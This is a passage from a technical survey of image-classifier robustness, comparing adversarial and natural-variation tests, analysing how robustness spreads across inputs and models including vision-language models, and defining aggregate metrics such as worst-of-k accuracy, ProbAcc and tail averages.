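The standard network leads the PGD-trained one by 9 points under faint noise but trails it by 35 under heavy noise. Training on Gaussian noise matches PGD training at the largest radius and beats it at the smaller ones, so "for free" seems too generous. PGD training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 11 points, and the better choice depends on how noisy the camera is.

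These products slightly understate mean neighbour accuracy because they omit noisy copies of images that a network misclassifies, even though it labels some of those copies correctly. This can't change the ranking at radius 0.12, because the standard network would reach only 49.8% even if it labelled every omitted copy correctly. At 0.03, the PGD-trained network would need to label more than half of its omitted copies correctly to catch up, which is unlikely because noise of this size rarely changes its correct labels.

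### From errors in noise to the nearest adversarial perturbation

The link between noise and adversarial perturbations has a geometric explanation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose boundary between classes is flat. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors on a fraction μ of noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

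d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The flat-boundary formula behind Han and colleagues' estimators can be solved for the distance to the nearest error. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, less than a twentieth of the distance from a CIFAR-10 image to a typical noisy copy of it.

Real networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. In one CIFAR-10 example, the predicted distance was 0.081 and PGD found an error at 0.159. In an ImageNet example, the predicted distance was 0.246 and PGD found an error at 0.189.

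A second result holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which bounds how much of a Gaussian distribution lies near a given set. To raise that median distance to 0.5 at σ = 0.1, a network would have to misclassify fewer than about three noisy copies in 10 million. The result applies only to distances from the noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that an error lies near the clean original.

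The formula for d helps explain why PRBench's benefit runs in one direction. Moving the boundary away from an image greatly reduces errors under noise. But at σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, moves a flat boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31, which increases the distance an attack must cover by about a third.

Ford and colleagues recommend testing proposed defences on noisy inputs as a simple check. Several published defences had appeared to stop attacks only because they left the attack's search without a useful gradient. None of those that Ford and colleagues examined improved accuracy on inputs with Gaussian noise, so this check would have raised doubts about them.

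The check has exceptions in both directions. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had bypassed still made a network substantially more robust to common perturbations. A developer using only the adversarial test would have rejected that defence.

### Fog, contrast and image frequency

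The geometric link is much weaker for changes that don't resemble noise. Ford and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on the 15 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Adversarial training helped with noise and many kinds of blur, but it cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe loss of contrast.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this pattern in terms of frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, for example from dark ground to bright sky, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but random noise contains all frequencies equally, so in relative terms it damages fine texture most. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

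Yin and colleagues argue that training on noise or pixel attacks teaches a network to ignore fine texture and rely more on slow changes. It then copes better with noise and worse with fog. Their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity, fit this account:

| Corruption | Standard training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
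| Shot noise (as in dim light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues tested the account more directly by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained on noise and the one trained on attacks tolerated the higher frequencies much better and the lowest ones slightly worse. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

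Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raised mean accuracy by almost 4 points, but the adversarially trained network scored 8% worse on Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error, with the standard network as the baseline. This metric divides a network's errors on each corruption by the baseline's errors before averaging, so extra errors in fog, where the baseline makes few, count heavily.

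Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the benchmark's fog and trained a network on it. The network's accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists frequency among several explanations of corruption robustness, including reliance on texture. It also cites a large-scale evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper in which several assumptions about such biases did not hold.

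AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on ordinary images, had the best average in the table. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which would have overlapped with the benchmark, it improved on standard training for 14 of the 15 corruptions. Training on varied transformations seems to have protected the network more broadly than training on worst-case pixel changes did.

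Even the file format can affect such a test. Ford and colleagues applied severe Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs in memory, and a network trained on noise labelled 57% of them correctly. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published versions of the same images, which the benchmark stores as compressed JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

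More recent comparisons include newer network designs, and some of these designs reverse their ranking between the two tests. *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. Twelve were convolutional networks, which process a picture by combining information from small neighbouring areas. The other two were transformers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another directly.

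For the natural test, they corrupted random patches covering about half of each image and measured accuracy inside and outside the patches. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the better transformer labelled 42.2% of the pixels inside the patches correctly and 77.7% of those outside, compared with 22.4% and 70.7% for the best convolutional network. With snow, the transformers were not clearly more accurate inside the patches, but their errors spread less to the surrounding clean areas than the convolutional networks' errors did.

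The transformers were highly vulnerable to attacks confined to part of the image, and the convolutional networks were less so. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute the transformers' vulnerability to the same long-range influence, which an attacker can exploit to cause errors far from the altered pixels. A developer who chose a network for a car using only one of the tests could end up with one of the weakest on the other. Both transformers were versions of SegFormer, so the contrast may not apply to transformers in general.

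The adversarial half of that study also needed its own method. A single perturbation rarely makes a network mislabel every pixel it could get wrong, because a change that makes it mislabel road may not affect how it labels cars. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues therefore attacked the same area repeatedly, each time targeting the pixels the network still labelled correctly. They counted a pixel as vulnerable if any attack changed its label, so the total combines results from several perturbed images.

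An adversarial test can also fail to distinguish networks that differ greatly in ordinary use. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes experiments on transformers with an internal layer of varying width. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with accuracy on clean images, but adversarial robustness was similarly low at every width.

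In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues examined whether protecting a network against one kind of change also protects it against another. They recorded how an attack or a natural change, such as motion blur, altered the values inside a small network that recognises clothing. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to those values and retrained the later layers on unaltered images. When the noise matched the change being tested, accuracy rose from 30% to 64% under strong motion blur and from zero to 55% under a strong pixel attack.

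Noise modelled on one gradient-based attack protected almost equally well against the others. Noise modelled on the effects of random pixel noise did nearly as well, giving 69% under a weaker attack, compared with 72% for noise modelled on the attack itself. This fits the link that Ford and colleagues found. Against natural changes, however, mismatched noise usually gave little or no benefit, so an evaluator can't assume that a good result for one natural change will hold for another.

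Robustness on medical images also depends on the type of change. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, one network's score ranged from 40.2% for motion blur to 77.0% for altered colour saturation. A larger network with higher accuracy on clean images scored higher on defocus (72.3% against 66.0%) but about the same on motion blur and saturation. The study follows PRBench's protocol, which may mean that it counts only images the network first labels correctly. If so, the 40.2% for motion blur corresponds to about 36% of all images. The study includes no adversarial test, so it can't show directly whether adversarial scores would have predicted these differences.

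Some evidence, however, suggests that the different kinds of robustness share a common component. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) proposes a robustness score based on a network's response to different frequencies. Across networks trained on ImageNet, the score correlates with errors under attack, errors under noise and blur, and mean corruption error. But adversarial errors and corruption errors could each correlate with the score and hardly correlate with each other. If the score had a correlation of 0.7 with both, the correlation between them could still be zero.

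The size of the perturbations used in adversarial training may also matter. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) broadly supports an earlier finding that adversarial training can make a network less reliable on images from a different source than its training images, but it identifies exceptions when the perturbations are small. Adversarial training can therefore help or harm performance on natural variation, so a developer has to measure its effect.

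### Training on models of natural variation

Developers who want robustness to snow can train on snow. The formula x′ = G(x, δ) from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, where G models a natural change and δ sets its strength, fits directly into the training objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(G(x, δ), y; θ) ]

The only difference from adversarial training on pixels is that G(x, δ) replaces x + δ. For snow, the search is for the snowfall that most increases the network's loss. G can be a formula, as it is for rotation, or a network trained to add snow to photographs. A simpler version of the training draws δ at random instead of searching for it.

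*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on pictures of traffic signs in snow and rain. Training with a learned model of the weather consistently beat standard training, adversarial training on pixels, and AugMix. Searching for the worst δ gave the most robust networks. Drawing δ at random took less computation, and the drop in performance was not statistically significant.

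That last result is plausible if δ has only a few dimensions, because random draws then cover most of the possibilities and a search adds little. It can't hold for pixel attacks, because random noise almost never reproduces them. The training also has the same problems as generated neighbours. If the model of snow sometimes hides the sign, the network learns from wrong labels. If the generated snow looks unlike real snow, the benefit may not carry over to real roads.

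### Separate scores in benchmarks and law

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) has separate leaderboards for maximum-norm attacks, L₂ attacks and common corruptions. For attacks, it measures worst-case accuracy with AutoAttack and treats the result as an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more errors. It scores corruptions by average accuracy over types and severities, since no attacker chooses them. It describes robustness to small norm-ball perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

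*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) makes the same separation within a single study. It reports four results for each network on seven medical datasets: accuracy on clean images, average accuracy over five kinds of corruption, and average accuracy under each of two pixel attacks. A hospital worried about poor scans can therefore check the corruption result on its own.

European law makes a similar distinction for high-risk AI systems. In the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), paragraph 4 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. Bad weather and tilted cameras seem to belong under paragraph 4, though it mentions neither. The article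 sets no numerical threshold for either kind of resilience. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

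## How robustness is spread across inputs

Natural-variation test results can differ greatly between images, even for the same network and kind of change. Zhong and colleagues measured this spread on three collections of small images, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (grey images of clothing, shoes and bags). They trained three networks on each collection, a ResN, a WRN and a VGG. They drew 50 neighbours of each image, using the same range of rotations and shifts as for the birds.

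Most CIFAR-10 images had a neighbour accuracy close to 1, but across the three networks, 42% of the test images scored below 0.75 and 20% below 0.50. Engstrom and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their grid of 775 rotations and shifts. Most images failed on only a few combinations, but a sizeable minority failed on a fifth or more. On MNIST, that minority was about 10% of the digits the network labelled correctly before any change.

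Most weak inputs count as successes in an ordinary accuracy test. The CIFAR-10 networks mislabelled about 10% of the original test images, but 42% were weak. Even if every mislabelled image was weak, the networks must have labelled at least three quarters of the weak images correctly. Among the training images, 40% scored below 0.75 and 16% below 0.50, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the weakness either.

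The 42% is an average over networks that differ a good deal. Zhong and colleagues don't list the share for each network, but it follows from the results they give for their tools for detecting weak inputs. The approximate shares of test images are:

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Below 0.75 | Below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResN | 89.3% | 51% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN | 90.6% | 40% | 18% |
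| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 89.0% | 36% | 17% |
| SVHN | ResN | 95.3% | 34% | 11% |
| SVHN | WRN | 95.2% | 27% | 9% |
| SVHN | VGG | 94.5% | 34% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResN | 93.5% | 64% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | WRN | 93.6% | 64% | 27% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG | 93.4% | 71% | 28% |

The Fashion-MNIST networks had higher test accuracy than the CIFAR-10 networks but far more weak inputs. Training may be part of the reason, because Zhong and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 2 pixels and left the other datasets unaltered. However, those other datasets included SVHN, which had the fewest weak inputs. The house numbers in SVHN's street photographs already vary in position and tilt, whereas the clothing in Fashion-MNIST is upright and centred, so the SVHN networks had probably seen more of this variation in training.

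Zhong and colleagues also report that 46% of inputs in "the whole data set" are weak at the 0.75 threshold, but they don't explain how they calculated this. The CIFAR-10 figures are lower, at 42% for test images and 40% for training images. The nine shares in the table average about 47%, so the 46% may be an average over all three datasets.

### How sampling error distorts the distribution

Each of these scores is an estimate from 50 neighbours, and errors in the estimates make the scores look more spread out than they are. Let a be an input's true neighbour accuracy and â the estimate from m independent neighbours. The error in â averages zero whatever the value of a, and its variance is a(1 − a)/m. The variance of the estimates across a dataset is therefore

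Var(â) = Var(a) + E[a(1 − a)]/m

where E is the average over all the inputs. The first term is the real variation between inputs, and the second comes from sampling.

As an extreme case, suppose every image in a dataset had a true score of 0.80. No image would be weak at a threshold of 0.75, but with 50 neighbours per image, about 19% would appear weak.

Real datasets have a wide spread of true scores, so sampling adds relatively little to it. It can still put many inputs on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose that 1,000 images have the true scores below. The last two columns give the number that an evaluator should expect to score below 0.75:

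| True score | Images | Appear weak with 50 neighbours | Appear weak with 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 37 | 70 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 117 | 105 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 304 | 325 |

The true scores have a standard deviation of 0.204. The standard deviation of the estimates is 0.209 with 50 neighbours and 0.221 with 15, so the overall spread is only slightly too large. With 50 neighbours, the evaluator counts 304 inputs as weak, close to the true count of 300, but 37 of those are not weak and it misses 33 that are. With 15 neighbours, it puts about 115 images in the wrong group.

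The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in this example because similar numbers of images lie just above and just below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, scores cluster near 1, so more images probably lie just above 0.75 than just below it. If so, sampling error makes the 42% slightly too high.

An evaluator can correct the spread without drawing more neighbours. The average of â(1 − â)/(m − 1) over the inputs estimates the sampling term, and subtracting it from the observed variance gives an estimate of the true variance. In the example with 15 neighbours, the observed variance is 0.0488 and the sampling term is 0.0073, which leaves 0.0415, the true value. To find which inputs are misfiled, the evaluator still has to draw more neighbours for the inputs near the threshold.

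### Where weak inputs lie

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a picture's representation, or feature vector, for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. This divides the space of feature vectors into one region per class, with flat boundaries between them. Tilting a photograph of a bird moves its feature vector. If the vector starts deep inside the "bird" region, the label is likely to stay the same, but if it starts near the edge, a similar movement can move it into another class's region.

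To see whether weak inputs lie near the edges, Zhong and colleagues first located a centre for each class by taking the median of every feature over the images of that class. For each image, they then calculated

r = (distance to the centre of its own class) / (distance to the nearest centre of another class)

An image with r = 0.5 is half as far from its own class centre as from the nearest other one. At r = 1, the two distances are equal.

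For WRN on CIFAR-10, weak inputs (those with a neighbour accuracy below 0.50) had an average r of 0.955, while strong inputs averaged 0.584. With the threshold at 0.75, the averages were 0.796 and 0.558. Cohen's d, the difference between the averages in standard deviations, was 1.74 at the lower threshold and 1.04 at the higher one. If r followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a random weak input would have a higher r than a random strong one 89% of the time at the lower threshold and 77% at the higher. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset and both thresholds, d was above 0.5 in all but one case.

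Part of this difference probably comes from images that the network mislabels before any change is made to them. The feature vector of such an image is already in the wrong region, so most of its neighbours are likely to be mislabelled too. WRN mislabelled 9.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and about 18% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.50, so mislabelled originals could make up as much as half of that group. Comparing only correctly labelled images would show more clearly whether being close to a boundary makes a correct prediction fragile.

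Weakness also depends on how far a variation moves the feature vector. On Fashion-MNIST, WRN's weak inputs at the 0.75 threshold had an average r of 0.496, lower than the average for its strong inputs on CIFAR-10. Values of r from two separately trained networks aren't strictly comparable, but these clothing images seem to have been well inside their own regions. Since the network had trained only on upright, centred clothing, a rotation may have moved their feature vectors a long way.

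The neighbours of a weak input also tend to receive several different wrong labels, and the weaker the input, the more varied the labels. The first bird, whose rotated copies received three different wrong labels, is typical. Many weak inputs may therefore lie where the regions of several classes meet. Zhong and colleagues use this variety of labels in one of their tools for detecting weak inputs.

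### Differences between classes

If some classes lie closer together than others, their images should be less robust on average. Han and colleagues compared classes using Gaussian pixel noise and found that a CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on airplanes, and a Fashion-MNIST network was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers. Fashion-MNIST also has classes for coats and shirts, which have much the same outline as pullovers, so pullovers probably lie closer to a boundary than sandals do. An average over all ten classes would overstate the network's robustness on pullovers.

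Han and colleagues also looked at the most and least robust images within each class. The least robust tended to have muted colours and an object that blended into its background, while the most robust were brightly coloured, with a strong contrast between object and background. These are impressions from a selection of extreme cases, but they also trained a small network to tell images with high robustness from those with low robustness. It was right on 92% of test images, which supports the idea that robustness to noise is visible in the image.

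The link with contrast makes sense for noise, since random changes of a given size hide a faint outline more easily than a bold one. It need not hold for rotation, which doesn't change the contrast. A classifier could be not very robust to noise on an image of a pale airplane against a pale sky, but robust to rotation on the same image if its training photographs show aircraft banking at many angles. Developers therefore need to compare classes separately for each kind of variation they expect.

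### Whether different networks share weak inputs

Zhong and colleagues' evidence shows that the weak inputs overlap somewhat from one network to another, but much less than they would need to for a developer to find them once and use the same list for every later network. The evidence therefore falls short of supporting their conclusion that robustness seems to belong to the images themselves, whichever network is tested.

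Zhong and colleagues found that robustness scores were distributed similarly across networks. They sorted the scores into 20 equal bins and compared the number of images in each bin between pairs of networks. For the CIFAR-10 test images, the correlations between these counts ranged from 0.956 to 0.995. But similar counts don't mean that the bins contain the same images. If one network scores 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 on four images, and another scores 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0 on the same images in the same order, their distributions are identical even though no image scores low on both.

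Zhong and colleagues also compared the scores image by image, which is a much better test. Between any two networks, the score changed by less than 0.2 for 60% of the images on CIFAR-10, 76% on Fashion-MNIST and 81% on SVHN. For the other 40% of CIFAR-10 images, the score changed by at least 0.2, enough to take an image from 0.90 to 0.70. Sampling error explains few of these changes. If an image had a true score of 0.75 on both networks, two estimates from 50 neighbours each would differ by 0.2 or more only about 3% of the time.

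Some of the 60% would also occur by chance, because high scores are common. On CIFAR-10, about 49% of the images scored at least 0.75 with ResN and about 64% with VGG. If the two networks' scores were unrelated, 31% of the images would still score at least 0.75 with both, and their two scores could differ by at most 0.25. The observed agreement is well above 31%, so the networks' scores are related.

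On CIFAR-10, 51% of the images were weak for ResN and 36% were weak for VGG, so at least 15% must have been weak for ResN but not for VGG, although the two networks' test accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. On Fashion-MNIST, however, VGG had the most weak inputs, so ResN is not simply a less robust design.

A direct test would count how many images are weak for both networks and allow for chance. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, uses a measure called error consistency to find out whether people and networks fail on the same images, and it would work equally well for lists of weak inputs. It is

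κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of images on which the two lists agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Identical lists give 1 and unrelated lists give 0. For ResN and VGG on CIFAR-10, c is about 0.50. The highest possible p is 0.85, which would require every image that is weak for VGG to be weak for ResN as well. So κ cannot be higher than 0.70, and may be much lower.

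Some images are probably weak for any network. If someone has mislabelled a photograph of a cat as "dog", every accurate classifier will get nearly all of the photograph's neighbours "wrong". Networks trained on the same images may also share gaps. But Han and colleagues describe robustness as a joint property of the model and the data point, which fits the results better than calling it intrinsic to the data. A developer therefore has to measure the scores again after replacing or retraining a network.

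### Large pretrained and vision-language models

The networks in these experiments were small, and larger models trained on far more images might have fewer weak inputs. Most studies of larger models measure consistency instead of neighbour accuracy, but their results still show whether changed answers are concentrated in certain inputs.

In Shifman and Weiss's test of image shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were completely stable on most photographs and quite unstable on the rest. A random shift at the largest setting, 9 pixels, changed DINOv2's label 4.1% of the time, but only 15.8% of the photographs changed label under any of the allowed shifts. A random shift must therefore have changed the labels of those photographs about 26% of the time. For OpenCLIP, a random shift changed the label 9.5% of the time and 34.8% of the photographs were affected, which gives a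 rate of about 27% among the affected photographs.

Robustness also depends on the kind of variation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested a version of CLIP on altered copies of 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. Accuracy fell steeply when the scale or viewpoint changed or the image was turned upside down, but rotating or shifting the image had little or no effect on average. The model may still be sensitive to these changes on individual inputs, because some answers may become wrong while others become right.

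Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can change many individual answers while their overall accuracy stays almost the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, and repeated them with shifted copies of the pictures. Out of 27,944 trials, the shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. Yet at least one shift changed the answer for about 17% of the pictures.

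Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested five other downloadable models on 27 altered versions of each picture. The changes included small shifts, crops, rescaling, 30-degree rotations and distracting text written across the picture. Depending on the model, 4% to 9% of the altered versions changed the answer, but 23% to 52% of the pictures had at least one version that did. In those pictures, about 18% of the versions, or roughly five out of 27, changed the answer.

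Most of the affected pictures may therefore not be weak at a threshold of 0.75, which would require the answer to change on more than a quarter of their versions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer changed on 7% of all versions, and 36% of the pictures were affected. If more than 28% of the pictures were weak, their changes alone would exceed 7% of all versions. So at most 28% of the pictures can be weak, and the true share is probably lower.

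Robustness depends on the task as well as the picture. On another set of questions, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to 31% of questions about the number of objects, compared with 14% of questions about the overall scene. Adding or removing a few pixels at the edge seems more likely to change a count than a judgement about whether the picture shows a kitchen.

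Text overlays make some of these totals hard to interpret. Overlays such as an instruction to answer "No" changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the pictures, whereas shifts did so for 19%. The figure for shifts is more relevant here because such an instruction is closer to an attack than to natural variation. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models may do better.

Within a model family, larger models have not reliably had fewer affected pictures. Wani and colleagues tested eight models from three families and found that 20% to 67% of pictures, depending on the model, had at least one altered version that changed the answer. The alterations again included overlays. In the Gemma-3 family, going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 47% to 53% but also raised the share of affected pictures from 47% to 67%. The largest model in the study had only 32 billion parameters,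 so the trend may not extend to the strongest models of late 2026.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also checked whether the same pictures were unstable for different models. They used the Matthews correlation, which is 1 when two models are stable on exactly the same pictures and 0 when there is no relation. Between pairs of the five models, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and was highest for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. If these correlations apply to the shares above, about 27% of the pictures would be unstable for both sizes, compared with 19% by chance. For the larger Qwen model and LLaVA-1.5, from different families, the overlap would be about 10%, compared with 8% by chance. Agreement between models from different families therefore seems slight, although Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the patterns as consistent across models.

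Agreement is easier to find in models' errors on unaltered pictures. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models and found that both missed between 32% and 37% of the questions that at least one of them missed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, had 461 items out of 2,876 (16%) that none of eight models solved in any of three runs. A model that repeatedly fails on an original picture will probably fail on most of its neighbours too, so many of these items are probably weak inputs for all eight.

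## Turning many local scores into one number

Suppose that two classifiers face the same 1,000 photographs. Classifier A labels 80% of the neighbours of every photograph correctly. Classifier B labels every neighbour of 800 photographs correctly and no neighbour of the other 200. If aᵢ is the neighbour accuracy of photograph i and n is the number of photographs, the mean neighbour accuracy is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ

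This is 80% for both classifiers, but they fail differently. A can get any photograph wrong if the camera happens to tilt badly, so its errors are hard to predict, but a majority vote can correct most of them. If an engineer ran A on 11 random neighbours of a photograph and took the majority label, it would be right about 98.8% of the time. The same vote would leave B at 80%, because B gets the same 200 photographs wrong every time. However, a developer could look for those 200 photographs and send similar ones to a person, which wouldn't work for A because its errors aren't concentrated in any group of photographs.

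### Worst cases, thresholds and tails

Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier labels every tested neighbour correctly:

(1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ in N(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

Here N(xᵢ) is the set of neighbours tested for input xᵢ. pm-k is one example of this score, with video frames as the neighbours. B scores 80%, and A scores 0% once the test is thorough enough to find an error among the neighbours of every photograph.

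When a tester uses several searches, an input should count as correct only if none of them finds an error. AutoAttack follows this rule, running each of its four attacks only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, that drew criticism for averaging over attacks instead. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different 20% of the images, the average accuracy is 80%, although the classifier resists both attacks on only 60% of the images.

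Worst-of-k accuracy replaces the thorough search with k random neighbours per input. An input with neighbour accuracy aᵢ has probability aᵢᵏ of passing, so the expected result is

Wₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢᵏ

For A, worst-of-ten accuracy is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With k = 5 it would be 33%, and with k = 50 almost zero. B scores 80% for any k. A worst-of-k figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports k.

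An evaluator who has already tested m neighbours of each input can estimate the chance that k random neighbours are all classified correctly without drawing more. If K of the m were correct, the estimate is the share of sets of k tested neighbours that contain no error. This is C(K, k) / C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For 45 correct out of 50 and k = 10, the estimate is 31.1%. Raising the observed accuracy of 0.9 to the tenth power gives 34.9%, but this shortcut is too high on average.

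Setting a tolerance gives another kind of aggregate. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure called ProbAcc, the share of inputs for which at most a fraction ρ of the neighbours fail:

ProbAcc(ρ) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ ≥ 1 − ρ]

With a tolerance of ρ = 0.25, this is the share of inputs that are not weak at the 0.75 threshold, so A scores 100% and B scores 80%. With ρ = 0.1, A drops to 0% and B stays at 80%. A small change in the tolerance can change which classifier looks better.

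The measure also works for tasks without class labels if the tester sets the largest acceptable error. Zhong and colleagues applied it to networks that predict steering angles, counting a prediction as wrong if it was too far from the correct angle. Of the driving scenes that one network handled correctly, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75 when the researchers added rain or fog.

To avoid choosing one tolerance, we can plot the share of inputs that score at least s, for every s from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is the mean neighbour accuracy. A's curve stays at 100% until s = 0.8 and then drops to zero, while B's is flat at 80%. The curves are clearly different, even though the area under each is 0.8.

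An average over the worst tail gives extra attention to bad results without reducing each input to a pass or a fail. One version sorts the inputs by score and averages the lowest tenth, which gives 80% for A and 0% for B. Robey and colleagues instead take the tail within each neighbourhood. For each input, they average the loss over the worst fraction ρ of its neighbours, and then average the results over all inputs. Finance uses the same calculation under the name conditional value at risk. If the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, accuracy in the tail is

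(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − (1 − aᵢ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, B scores 80% and A scores 0%, because A misclassifies every neighbour in the worst tenth of each neighbourhood. Anyone reporting accuracy on "the worst 10%" therefore has to specify whether that means 10% of inputs or 10% of each input's neighbours, since the two measures rank A and B in opposite orders.

| Aggregate | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
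| Mean neighbour accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 80% |
| Worst-of-ten accuracy | 11% | 80% |
| Share of weak inputs (below 0.75) | 0% | 20% |
| ProbAcc(0.25) | 100% | 80% |
| ProbAcc(0.1) | 0% | 80% |
| Average over the worst 10% of inputs | 80% | 0% |
| Average over the worst 10% of each input's neighbours | 0% | 80% |

The result also depends on the order of the steps. Levene and Harris (2026) average first in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. They add noise to the inputs in a dataset, calculate the network's average error, repeat this many times, and report the level that the average error stays below in 95% of the repetitions. If a tester did the same with accuracy, using one random neighbour of each of the 1,000 photographs, A would score at least about 78% in 95% of the repetitions and B exactly 80% in all of them. The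 results are nearly the same because chance successes and failures cancel out over so many photographs. This method measures how much the overall score varies between rounds of noise, but it can't show how robustness differs between inputs.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that most people want something between the two extremes. Worst-case accuracy can hinge on a failure so rare that it would never happen in practice, while an average can hide a small but real region of failures. They propose a scale that runs from one to the other. For an input x with loss ℓ(x′) at neighbour x′, they calculate

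(E[ℓ(x′)^q])^(1/q)

and average it over the inputs. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest one counts.

With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, the formula becomes (1 − aᵢ)^(1/q). B's average loss is 0.20 at every q. A's rises from 0.20 at q = 1 to 0.45 at q = 2 and 0.85 at q = 10, and it approaches 1 as q grows. Rice and colleagues assume a smooth loss, such as one calculated from the network's predicted probabilities. With a loss of only 0 or 1, the limit would miss any failure with zero probability, such as an error at one exact angle.

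Random sampling estimates this measure badly when q is large. Suppose 1% of an input's neighbours have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. At q = 4, the true value is 3.16, and it comes almost entirely from the high-loss 1%. But a sample of 50 neighbours has a 61% chance of containing no high-loss neighbours, in which case the estimate is 0.1.

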